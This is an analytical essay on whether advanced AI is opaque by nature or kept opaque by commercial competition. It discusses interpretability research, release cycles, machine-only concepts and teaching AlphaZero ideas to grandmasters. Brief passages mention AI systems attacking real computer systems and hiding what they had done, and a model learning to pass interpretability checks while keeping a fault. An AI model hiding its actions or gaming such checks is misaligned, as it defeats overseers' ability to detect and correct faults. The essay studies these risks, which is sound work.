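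Strangeness can also make a system harder to understand without making it more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that people struggle to understand even an octopus's goals, although people and octopuses both have to find food and mates. AI shares less with people than an octopus does, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that the stranger an intelligence is, the easier it is to miss what it is doing. One of their examples is image classifiers that mislabel pictures after changes too small for anyone to see. Experiments suggest that the classifiers respond consistently to features invisible to people. Researchers could detect this dependence by experiment, which supports Deutsch's point about tools, but detecting it is only a first step towards understanding it.

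### A billion steps at ten seconds each

Deutsch grants that brains have limited speed and memory, but treats both as practical matters. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who joined him in Walker's conversation, objects that a universal machine needs an "arbitrary amount of time and computing power" to do everything. Pinker was talking about how companies might build AI, but his objection also applies to people reading an AI's explanations.

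Suppose an explanation consists of *N* elementary steps, each as simple as a line of school algebra. If a reader spends *t* seconds on each step and works *H* hours a year, reading it takes

years = *N* · *t* / (3,600 · *H*)

Ten seconds a step is fairly quick for someone who has to see how each step follows from earlier ones. At that pace, a reader who works 250 eight-hour days a year, or 2,000 hours, gets through 720,000 steps. The last column below assumes that somebody has replaced every thousand steps with one summary line, which also takes ten seconds to read.

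| Steps in the explanation | Reading every step | Reading only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4 years | 2.8 hours |
| 1 billion | 1,390 years | 1.4 years |

A billion steps would take a person about 35 careers of 40 years each. If examining one chess position counts as one step, Stockfish can take a billion steps in two seconds on the best machines.

Summaries help greatly, but someone has to check that they are right. A thousand people could divide the billion steps between them and check a million each in 1.4 years. One person could then read the million summary lines in another 1.4 years, or a summary of the summary in an afternoon. The total labour is still about 1,390 person-years, a large project but one that a patient laboratory without rivals could do. With a trillion steps, the total would be about 1.4 million person-years, and even the thousand-to-one summary would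 take one person 1,390 years to read.

Sometimes a summary also removes most of the work. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes nearly a billion steps. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three steps, and a short proof shows why it works for every *n*. Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, argues that most understanding is like this. No astronomer could memorise every recorded observation of the planets, but many understand planetary motion completely, because one fairly simple theory covers it all.

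The addition has a short explanation because every step follows the same rule. A thousand steps that each depend on different details may have no accurate one-line summary, and a reader who relies on an inaccurate one will follow a different argument from the system's. So the reading time depends mostly on how regular the system's reasons are, and universality doesn't imply that they are regular.

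### Notation, specialists and tools

Defenders of Deutsch's view can reply that estimates like these have always underestimated people. Someone who knew only tally marks would need a billion strokes to write a billion, which takes ten digits in decimal notation. Specialists and instruments have also extended human understanding. Deutsch quotes the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I," which is attributed to Einstein.

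This is a good reason not to treat present human limits as permanent. But notation can shorten only what has a shorter form, and the successes of science come disproportionately from subjects where people found one. These successes are weaker evidence about subjects such as the weather a year ahead, where nobody has found a simple theory that predicts the details.

Division of labour has a limit too, even when the subject can be split neatly into parts. Deutsch tells Harris that he can usually accept a doctor's recommendation because he assumes that the process behind it is roughly the one he would have followed himself with enough time and background, and that other people have been correcting its errors. He holds the same kind of theory about aircraft maintenance and calls it fragile. To rely on an AI system in the same way, people would need a theory of how it reached its results, which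 they lack when the system is opaque.

Tools can extend human understanding further than notation and specialists can, but at some point the tool understands the explanation instead of the person using it. A review on Fourmilab restates Deutsch's claim that people can explain everything, if necessary by building scientific instruments, computers and perhaps eventually "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". Including such descendants makes the claim much easier to accept, but then it is no longer about the people who would have to live with the AI now. Brain implants raise the same problem, because someone with a greatly enlarged memory might understand the system while everyone else would have to trust that person's account.

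## The case that competition is what keeps AI opaque

Deutsch argues that people could follow any explanation given enough time, but AI developers have very little. They study their models but replace them within months, partly because they fear their rivals. In the strongest version of this argument, competition is what keeps AI opaque, even when the systems are far above human level.

People who build AI often say that capability is running ahead of understanding. Horvitz wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (June 2024) that the abilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. In July 2026 chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, which Clark reproduces in full, warning that AI might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Blaming competition for this widening gap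 requires showing how competition reduces understanding and what would happen without it, because the gap alone doesn't establish its cause.

### Amodei's race and its 2027 target

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He hoped for a tool like a hospital's MRI scanner that could check a finished model for faults such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before the scanner.

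Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei had some grounds for optimism. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, in some cases with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers had also found over 30 million patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, that seemed to correspond to separate concepts. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, so they had probably found at most 3% of the patterns in Sonnet.

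He treats time as the main shortage. He hoped the United States could use a lead of one or two years, but by his own dates that would not close even the shortest gap unless the research also sped up, so he also asked for more researchers.

It isn't yet clear whether Anthropic will meet the target. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reports that interpretability has become an important part of how it assesses its models. Interpretability evidence appears in all the recent system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the methods catch most problems. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so researchers can calculate the proportion they catch only when somebody has planted the problems.

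Other signs are less encouraging. VandeHei and Allen quote Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard". He said his field would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. In October Anthropic retired a broader alignment goal, which it had set a deadline of 1 October to meet, while it considers which goals would be more effective.

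In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It could therefore still reach the 2027 target without understanding much more about the mechanism, just as a scan can reveal a tumour without showing why it grew.

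### Where the money and people go

A company that builds a better model can sell it, but if it discovers how networks work and publishes the result, its rivals benefit too. Suppose a piece of interpretability research would cost 30 and bring benefits worth 100, shared equally among five companies. Each company would gain only 20, so none would pay for the research alone. A company with no rivals would gain the whole 100, so it would pay for the research. This is a good reason to expect competition to reduce spending on understanding, even if every company wants to understand its models.

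The available figures don't show how large the effect is. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Anthropic needs computing power both to develop models and to run Claude for customers, and the total doesn't show how much was spent on interpretability.

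Staff transfers provide a little more evidence. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It then began moving more than 100 others. Much of this work is not interpretability, but the transfers show that the company could move skilled people from capability to safety when it chose to. A shortage of talent therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

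Competition can also encourage understanding. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value explanations. Mortgage lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions, so a model that can't provide reasons is hard to sell to them. But a lender mainly needs the reasons for individual decisions. It would have much less incentive to pay for a complete account of the network's mechanism, and almost none to pay for research into how the next network will behave.

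### Replaced before anyone understands them

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the season's new models, alongside others from Anthropic and Google. Researchers who began studying the first version on its release day had less than three months before a newer one appeared. They could continue their work, but the public would by then be using a system they hadn't studied.

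Whether this matters depends on how much they can reuse. Suppose it takes *s* months to understand a model from scratch, a fraction *c* of that work carries over from the previous model, and a new model appears every *g* months. Researchers can keep up only if

(1 − *c*) · *s* ≤ *g*

If understanding a model from scratch takes two years and a new one appears every three months, researchers can keep up only if seven-eighths of the work carries over from each model to the next. With a new model every year, only half would need to carry over. Slower releases would therefore help a great deal if understanding a model from scratch takes a few years. If it takes a century, 99% of the work would need to carry over even with annual releases.

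Nobody knows the value of *c*. Methods probably carry over better than findings, because a technique for locating patterns can work on the next network even if the patterns are in different places. But some methods become less useful as models change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who relied on reading the chain of thought would learn less about this model, however well they understood its predecessors.

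Fast releases can also take researchers away from basic questions. Lindsey says his team changed its priorities partly because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done. Someone has to find out why, and the people best qualified to do so would often otherwise be studying how networks work in general. Even a single incident can produce more evidence than people can read. VandeHei and Allen report that outside investigators of July's attack on Hugging Face had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

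The change of priorities doesn't prove that competition was responsible, though. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems more directly useful for making AI go well. Both teams might have continued with the original programme if they had faced less urgent problems, or if it had been going better. Both explanations could be true, and we can't determine how much weight to give each from the decision to change course alone.

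Haste could also make interpretability tools less reliable. Amodei warns companies against training a model directly on what these tools find in it, because the tools would then no longer provide an independent check. The model might learn to pass the check while keeping the fault. A company that finds a fault a week before a launch has a strong incentive to ignore this warning, since training the model until the tools no longer detect the fault is quicker than finding its cause.

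### Why readable designs lose

AI researchers once worked mostly with systems they could read. In Masters of Scale's *flourishing in the age of ai*, Eric Horvitz recalls that researchers in his graduate years "kind of understood everything about what we were doing". His example is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact and the links between nodes carry probabilities. A tiny one for a clinic might contain three numbers: 5% of patients have flu, 90% of those with flu have a fever, and 10% of the others have a fever. The chance that a patient with a fever has flu is then

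(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

A doctor can check each labeled number and see how it affects the answer. Horvitz is among many researchers surprised by how powerful deep neural networks have become, and the numbers in those networks have no such labels.

Developers could try to make neural networks more readable by changing what they train them to do. Instead of reducing only the loss *L*, they could reduce

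*L* + *λ* · *U*

where *U* measures how hard the network is to read and *λ* sets how much performance they will give up to make it easier. Someone would first have to find a good measure of *U*, which is a serious research problem in itself. Amodei writes that the learning and operation of current models are not optimised "in the slightest" for human readers, which amounts to setting *λ* to zero.

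If readability requires any extra computing, a developer who chooses a positive *λ* gets a weaker model from the same amount of computing. The legibility cost is the ratio of the computing needed for a readable system to that needed for an equally capable unrestricted one. If the ratio were two and applied to everything Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, that spending would rise to $17.9 billion, more than the company's revenue of $16.3 billion. A monopolist could try to recover the difference by raising prices, but a company with rivals would risk losing customers to someone selling an unreadable model for less.

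Companies with rivals still have some choice. Mathur reports that before Anthropic trains a model with a major new algorithm, it now assesses how well people could monitor that model. It could therefore reject an improvement that made its models too hard to monitor. Rejecting it would be harder if the improvement were large and a competitor had already adopted it.

Anthropic's own statements suggest it would feel that pressure strongly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-sale prospectus as saying that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its commitments to slow or stop on its own when it could not show that the risks were under control.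 These reports are useful evidence of how the company sees its position, but weaker evidence of what it would do without rivals, because blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse for doing what it already wanted to do.

### Would a monopolist do any better?

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei doubts that companies could slow down even within democratic countries, "given the incredible economic value of AI". Most of that value would remain without competition. A monopolist would still want revenue, and a world government would still want cures and economic growth. Either could train models for results in the same way, without having to make them readable. This supports the more moderate view that competition only makes opaque systems arrive sooner.

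The disagreement comes down to how long a developer without rivals would be willing to wait. Suppose the *t*-th month spent studying a model is worth *V*(*t*). Each month of delay costs *d* in lost benefits from the next model, and rivals add a further penalty *r*. The developer keeps studying as long as

*V*(*t*) ≥ *d* + *r*

Suppose *V*(*t*) = 24 − *t*, so that each month of study is worth slightly less than the one before. Let *d* be 8 and *r* be 10. With rivals, the developer stops studying the model after 6 months. Without them, *r* is zero and it stops after 16. If understanding the model takes 10 months, competition is what keeps it opaque, because a developer without rivals would study it for long enough. If understanding takes 20 months, even a developer without rivals stops four months short. It learns much more than one with rivals would, but the model is still partly opaque.

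The objection doesn't depend on any limit to the human mind. In the second case, the opacity was avoidable, because four more months of study would have removed it.

Defenders of the strong view can reply that a monopolist would be more patient than this, because it would keep the full benefit of its research and bear more of the harm if a system went wrong. A world government that expected to live with its AI for centuries might value understanding it very highly. It could also use existing, better-understood systems to look for cures in the meantime, which would reduce *d*. These points are reasonable, and they make it likely that a careful monopolist would understand more than today's companies do. But a monopolist might not be careful, and it would have no competitor to embarrass it by explaining that competitor's models better.

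The history of engineering gives the moderate view some support. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks with steam engines, which people used long before they understood the science behind them. James Watt's patent protected his improved engine from direct imitation until 1800, yet Sadi Carnot's founding work of thermodynamics did not appear until 1824. Watt didn't need a general theory of heat engines to make money by saving his customers coal. Still, because a steam engine can't form plans against its owner, the people who control a superhuman AI would have a much stronger reason to study it.

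### Evidence that would separate the two views

The best evidence would come from a developer with a comfortable lead. The strong view would look much more plausible if the developer spent a year of that lead studying its current model before training another, and the moderate view would look more plausible if it spent the year selling products and training the next model. Such leads are rare. According to Mathur, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, but mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. A company with rivals will therefore sometimes accept a delay, but this example doesn't show that it would use a longer one to study how its models work.

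Older models provide another test, since nobody is racing to improve them. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has long been too weak to matter commercially. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. By October 2026, at Goodfire, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. He blames the earlier failure on poor tools and a lack of imagination. His example is a neuron in an image model that responds to a seemingly arbitrary mixture of foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

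If he is right, much of GPT-2 XL's opacity was not inherent to the network, because people came to understand it better without changing it. A sample of 500 puts the figure within about four percentage points either way, so sampling error matters less than whether having "one main meaning" is enough. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, and possibly dangerous, when it fires together with another. It is also too early to know whether the approach will work on much larger models.

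The result also complicates the case against competition, because Cammarata worked with modern AI tools that competition helped produce quickly. Anthropic's researchers likewise use AI systems to label the patterns they find. If progress in interpretability depends on capable AI, then ending competition would slow interpretability research as well as the development of the systems being studied. Researchers might learn much less in thirty years without competition than in thirty years with today's tools. The strong view is therefore most plausible if people can stop advancing AI at a point where it is capable enough to help with the research but still simple enough to study.

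Competition may explain today's opacity but not the opacity of later systems. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company described three milestones in the loss of interpretability. First, people might be unable to understand how a model works at all. Second, the model might stop using a readable chain of thought. Third, it might do things that people couldn't understand even if it tried its best to explain them, just as a ten-year-old couldn't understand how a language model works. More time and different design choices could plausibly prevent the first two. The comparison with a ten-year-old is less clear, because children can grow up and learn how language models work. It supports a permanent limit only if adults have no similar way to become able to understand a superhuman system.

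## Whether AI concepts can be translated into human ones

When Anthropic's researchers found the pattern that led a model to end a line with "rabbit", they could name it because people already have the concept of a rabbit. A network might also rely on patterns that people have no concept for. Even with no rivals and plenty of time, researchers could record exactly when such a pattern occurs and what it does without understanding it. How serious this would be depends on why people lack the concept.

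A network uses a concept if the network represents it internally, while a person has the concept if they can tell which new cases fall under it and reason about what follows.

### Three ways to lack a concept

People might lack a concept only because nobody has thought of it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) imagine a pattern in a language model that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. No language has a word for this, but anyone can understand it from one sentence.

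Other concepts take years of preparation to understand. The curvature of spacetime means little to someone who doesn't know the mathematics, but physics students learn it every year. Some of an AI system's concepts might likewise be understandable only to specialists.

Finally, some concepts might be beyond any human's understanding, either because human minds are unable to grasp them (cognitive closure) or because even the shortest account of them is too long to take in. Suppose a model sorts blood samples into two groups using 10,000 measurements, the effect of each measurement depends on all the others, and no shorter rule gives the same groups. People could list the samples in each group but would never see what those samples had in common.

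A system would be intrinsically opaque only if it used concepts that no human could learn. If specialists can learn a concept, a laboratory that takes the time can train them. But the three situations look the same at first, because in each one researchers see a pattern they have no name for.

### Counting distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues write *M* for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder is

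*X* = *M* \ *H*

AI concepts that people cannot describe in familiar terms have been called xeno-representations, from the Greek word for a stranger. A system could be far more capable than people, have unusual goals or propose surprising theories without having any xeno-representations, since people might be able to describe its abilities, goals and theories in familiar terms.

The definition depends on which concepts people have now. A distinction that nobody has thought of belongs to *X* today and moves to *H* once somebody explains it, so *X* includes all three situations above. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say they don't aim to show that unfamiliar representations can never be understood. So even a proof that *X* has members today would not show that any of them are intrinsically opaque.

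Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. A network's activations specify its internal state at any moment. Let *Z* be the set of all possible states. A yes-or-no distinction, such as whether the model is representing Paris, picks out a subset of *Z*, so there are as many possible distinctions as subsets. People describe things with finite strings of symbols, and one could in principle put all such strings in a numbered list. If activations could vary continuously, *Z* would be infinite, and Cantor's theorem shows that no numbered list can include every subset of an infinite set. Some distinctions would then have no description.

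Computers store activations with limited precision, so *Z* is finite. If it has *N* states, there are 2ᴺ distinctions, but most of them have no short description. For example, a toy network of ten on-or-off units has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ distinctions, or about 10³⁰⁸. With 26 letters and a space, there are only about 10²⁸⁶ strings of up to 200 characters, so almost none of the distinctions could have a string of its own.

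The same calculation applies to a row of ten light switches, which do not use concepts beyond human reach. It counts every subset of the states, however arbitrary, whereas *M* contains only distinctions that the model reliably tracks and uses. Pierucci and colleagues grant this point and say that counting cannot settle whether trained models use any distinctions outside human concepts, which is an empirical question. Yampolskiy's count of strings that cannot be shortened had a similar weakness.

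Another problem with the infinite version is that a model's weights and code form a finite string. A program made from those weights can compute any distinction the model computes, so the program is itself a finite description of that distinction. This description may be billions of numbers long, and a reader may learn nothing from it. As with the lender's network, whether people can understand the distinction depends on whether a much shorter description exists.

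### Locating a pattern and saying what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes locating a representation from interpreting it, two achievements that researchers often report together. Researchers have located a representation when they can detect it repeatedly and change it with consistent effects on the model's output. They have interpreted it when they can say which distinction it encodes. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical pattern that certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social interactions all activate. Researchers might know which other patterns it resembles, and that suppressing it reliably changes how the model plans, but still be unable to say briefly what it represents.

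Pierucci and colleagues would look for patterns that researchers can find reproducibly, that affect the computation, and that resist stable labels. Resistance to labels is by itself weak evidence that a concept can't be translated into human ones. A network can store several concepts in overlapping patterns, so a pattern that is hard to name may combine two ordinary concepts that researchers have failed to separate. Researchers may also fail to imagine the right label, as they did at first with Nick Cammarata's neuron for pointed objects.

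Nobody has yet confirmed a xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues list many possible kinds, such as the "echoid" and the "latent attractor", but all are hypothetical. They argue that the lack of confirmed examples is weak evidence that none exist, because most methods can find only what researchers already have words for. To build a probe, for instance, researchers label sentences as true or false and then search for a pattern that separates the two groups, so a successful search finds something related to truth. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers commonly judge its results by whether people can label them.

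I think they are right about this. Suppose researchers search a network for 100 human concepts and find 90. The search would find the same 90 whether the network also contained ten patterns that match no human concept or ten million. But this only shows that *X* could be large without anyone having noticed, and gives no reason to think that it is.

Language models are likely to have a large *H*, since they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues agree, but describe pressures that could weaken this resemblance to human concepts. They cite experiments in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when their reward depended only on succeeding at a task. A developer without rivals would also want its agents to succeed, so ending competition would not remove this pressure. But the agents drifted only when the researchers imposed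 no further constraints on the language. The resulting opacity would therefore be avoidable, provided that the constraints did not reduce performance too much.

Models may also learn from instruments that distinguish things differently than human senses do. An electronic nose, for example, records a smell as the changing responses of an array of gas sensors. A network could find patterns in these signals that don't match any smell a person can name. Chemists might still explain many of these patterns by identifying the molecules responsible.

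### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, says that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts because the world itself favours them. Most details of a system have little effect on anything far away. The sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, but someone predicting the planets' orbits needs little more than its mass and position. In general, a good summary of a system satisfies

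P(distant effects | every detail) ≈ P(distant effects | summary)

where P stands for probability. Any predictor with limited memory does well to keep the summary and drop the rest, whether it is a brain or a neural network. Wentworth's further claim is that ordinary human concepts are mostly summaries of this sort. If so, a capable AI system should have them too, and *H* should cover most of what matters.

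The hypothesis is most persuasive for things that people already predict. Which summary is useful depends on the question. For example, an astronomer forecasting solar flares needs to know about the sun's magnetic field as well as its mass. A superhuman system would presumably predict things that people never have, and might need summaries that people have never needed. Those summaries could be natural in Wentworth's sense, meaning that any sufficiently capable system would find them, and still be unfamiliar or very long. A system with more memory can also keep details that people have to drop.

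*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that different networks come to resemble one another. It proposes that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single ideal reality behind appearances. The most striking evidence comes from comparing models trained on images with models trained on text.

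The comparison needs no matching of individual neurons. Researchers take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two lists share:

overlap = (neighbours in both lists) / 10

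Two unrelated models would score about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that scores rise with the ability of the language model.

Other similarity measures use all the distances between items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can inflate these global measures. When a network has more units per layer, chance resemblances raise the score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks give them more chances to find a match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

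To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times. If *s* is the real score and *c* is a high score by the standard of the shuffled data, the calibrated score is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or zero if *s* is below *c*. For example, a raw score of 0.40 looks respectable, but if shuffled data can reach 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14.

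Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the calibration weakened the global trend and left the local one almost unchanged. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

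Researchers still disagree about how much the models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length, and found that different models' trees converge in the links they contain. It took this as evidence that models share global structure as well as local neighbourhoods. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. It also found that Gröger's calibration can remove a global trend when applied to the highest score over many layers. When the layer was fixed in advance, the trend kept its direction. The paper regards global convergence as an open question.

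For translation, the size of the agreement matters more than the trend. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 13.5% between one vision model and one language model on the 1,024 pairs, or fewer than one and a half shared neighbours out of ten. When they drew the neighbours from 15 million pairs, the overlap fell to 0.8%. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with captions about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible but rely on different distinctions. The test also becomes stricter as the collection grows, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of the fall, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when the number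 of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

The models therefore seem to agree fairly well on broad categories and much less on finer distinctions. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to know roughly what a system is dealing with, but less so for understanding superhuman performance, which may well depend on fine distinctions that people don't make.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

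Even complete agreement among models would not show that people could understand them. Two ultraviolet cameras will record the same markings on a flower, though nobody can see them. Pierucci and colleagues likewise argue that networks might converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. The Platonic hypothesis could therefore be true even if *X* is large.

Convergence among models could lead away from human concepts. If capable models approach the best available account of reality, they will resemble people only where human concepts are already close to that account. Elsewhere, the models would increasingly agree with one another and diverge from people. Shared concepts would still help researchers, who could translate a concept in one model and reuse the translation in the next. A larger fraction of their work would then carry over between models, which is important whether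 or not developers are racing.

Models may also agree for reasons other than representing the world accurately. They often learn from similar data, and if most photographs of cows show grass, two models may both fail to distinguish the animal from its background. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation unless it has a stronger criterion for what a pattern represents.

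*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that, if human brains share the common representation proposed by the Platonic hypothesis, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones. So should models that learn from a wider range of tasks or from several kinds of data. But even a close match would not guarantee that people could understand a model's concepts, because people don't understand everything their own brains represent.

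### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack, as people often do when they meet an unfamiliar concept. They argue that larger models won't automatically come to share human concepts, because a system that outperforms people probably relies on something people don't know. They also note that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, since researchers have taught four top grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.

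Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even if existing words could always describe a concept at greater length, because long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone with no word for "house" could describe one each time, but would have trouble arriving at ideas like "houseboat" or "courthouse". I find this a convincing account of why new words are useful, but a new word wouldn't help with a concept that nobody can learn, because it would only point to the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a successful new word has to refer to something a learner can grasp.

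Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start by teaching the model a new word. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They add one word with a new embedding, freeze everything else in the model, and adjust only the new numbers until a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" produces the kind of answer in their examples. As a first demonstration, they trained words for the length and variety of answers, and another for a model's own standard of a good answer.

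*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, on Gemma, a small Google model. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and examples of the concepts. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant. Although it had never seen definitions, it described the word for wrong answers as producing answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning.

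A description like this might be a plausible invention, so the researchers replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Full descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. This is a good test of whether a description works on the model. But a second, stronger model wrote each description after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and it could have used the style of those answers as well as their content. For example, a model with a word for brevity might simply give short answers.

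Single synonyms did much worse, closing 25% of the gap on average for the first suggestion, but some had surprising effects. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant a one-sentence answer. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Google's larger Gemini model had never learned the new word, yet the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the models' behaviour in ways people would not expect from their meaning.

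These synonyms are weaker evidence of alien concepts than their name suggests. "Lack" is an odd word for brevity, but everyone understands brevity, and the researchers discovered the connection by counting sentences. The case is more like Davidson's example of a companion who calls a ketch a "yawl" than like a language nobody could translate. Both models also come from Google, so their agreement may reflect similar training. Some of the other synonyms may be artifacts of the method. Training for the new word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and the model's suggested synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

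Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another company's model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average reply from 303 words to 53, but an ordinary English instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, the English instruction worked better than the new word. When asked about the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced made-up words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, because it had never appeared in an answer during training.

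English could be expected to do well, because people had chosen both concepts and could already describe them. The same is true of most concepts in the Gemma study. One exception was a word for answers that the stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable, a standard that no person had written down. Gemma met this standard 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. The word could therefore convey the standard to another model, but the study did not test whether people could learn it.

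Researchers could test translation directly by starting with a pattern in a model that they have located but cannot name. They could train a new word for it, collect the model's descriptions of it, and see whether people who studied those descriptions could predict which new inputs would activate the pattern. If specialists succeeded and beginners failed, the concept would be difficult but learnable. If everyone failed, the concept might be beyond human understanding, or the descriptions might be poor, and researchers would have to try better descriptions before they could tell which.

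## What people have learned from superhuman game players

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn concepts that a machine found without their help. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts missing from human chess, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

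### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that if some idea lies behind the preferred line, the network's activations should show more of it there than in the worse lines. They represented each idea as a list of numbers *v*, one for each unit in a layer of the network, and required that

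*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the same for a worse line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Many lists can meet this requirement, so Schut and colleagues chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

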